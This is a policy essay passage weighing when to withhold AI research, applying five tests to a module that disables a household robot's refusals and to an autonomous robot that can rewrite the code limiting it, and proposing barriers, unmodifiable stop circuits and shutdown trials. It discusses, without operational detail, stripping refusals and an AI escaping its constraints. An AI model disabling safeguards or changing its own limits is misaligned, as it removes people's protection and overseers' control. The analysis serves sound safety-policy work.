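These arguments suggest five questions to ask before withholding an architecture:

1. **Specific hazard.** Can the researchers say who would get hurt, and how? "It could be misused" is true of every architecture.
2. **Real added capability.** Would the design let someone do harm that is difficult without it?
3. **Few substitutes.** Would that person struggle to get the same result from something already public?
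4. **Enforceability.** Can people recognise the work, and will the groups able to release it cooperate?
5. **An end condition.** What result would end the restraint, and who is allowed to look for it?

If a design fails any of the first three tests, the risk of misuse gives little reason to keep it secret. If it passes those but fails the fourth, withholding it probably won't work, and the effort should go into repairs or liability rules instead. Researchers can usually meet the fifth by writing down a condition, which protects against mistakes in their answers to the other four.

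A module that disables refusal in a popular household robot would pose a specific hazard to people near an operator who orders violence. How much capability it adds depends on what the refusals prevented. For a model like Claude Fable 5.1, which refused to stab the doll in Robocurve's test, the module would add a lot for openly violent orders. It would add almost nothing for dangerous orders that sound innocent, because the model seldom refused those.

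Attackers also have substitutes for the module, which is a bigger problem for the case for withholding it. An attacker could choose a model that rarely refuses, such as GPT-6 Astra. If the robot's safeguard is a paragraph of instructions, its owner can delete it. The module becomes worth withholding if most manufacturers train refusals into their models and those refusals are hard to remove in other ways.

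Withholding the module would be easier to enforce than withholding most control research, because it is a particular file that perhaps only one team has. Developers may want versions without refusals for their own safety tests. One suggestion in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* was to make such versions only for individual tests and delete them afterwards. Withholding could sensibly end once the manufacturer has changed the robot and an independent team can no longer use the module to disable its refusals. Until then, the team that has the module could publish the failure rate without the file.

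"A robot that sets its own goals" is too broad a description to identify a specific hazard. In a small way, it applies even to a vacuum cleaner that decides which room is dirtiest. The hazard becomes specific only when researchers describe a strong robot that works near people, can start tasks nobody ordered, and can rewrite the code that limits it.

An autonomous robot adds little to the risk of misuse. A burglar or dictator already has goals and wants a machine that will pursue them, so an obedient robot is an easy and better substitute. The main danger is an accident, and the second and third tests matter much less for accidents. A laboratory can prevent its own accidents by not running the robot among people, even if every other laboratory continues, so restraint by one group does more to prevent accidents than to prevent misuse.

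It would be nearly impossible to keep the idea secret, since many ordinary planners generate goals of some kind. A restriction on where the robot runs is easier to check. A laboratory, insurer or safety regulator could require that such a robot stay in simulation or behind a barrier, with a stop circuit that its software cannot change.

The restriction also needs an end condition that a robot could meet. *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* demands complete certainty that a machine is harmless, which would make the restriction permanent. Researchers could instead require an independent team to stop the robot 3,000 times, in varied situations and after it has changed its own code. If the robot stopped safely every time, and the trials were independent and representative of ordinary use, the team could be 95% confident that it would fail to stop less than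 once in 1,000 attempts. That might be good enough to let a laundry-folding robot out from behind the barrier, but it would not be enough for a robot that carries a gun.
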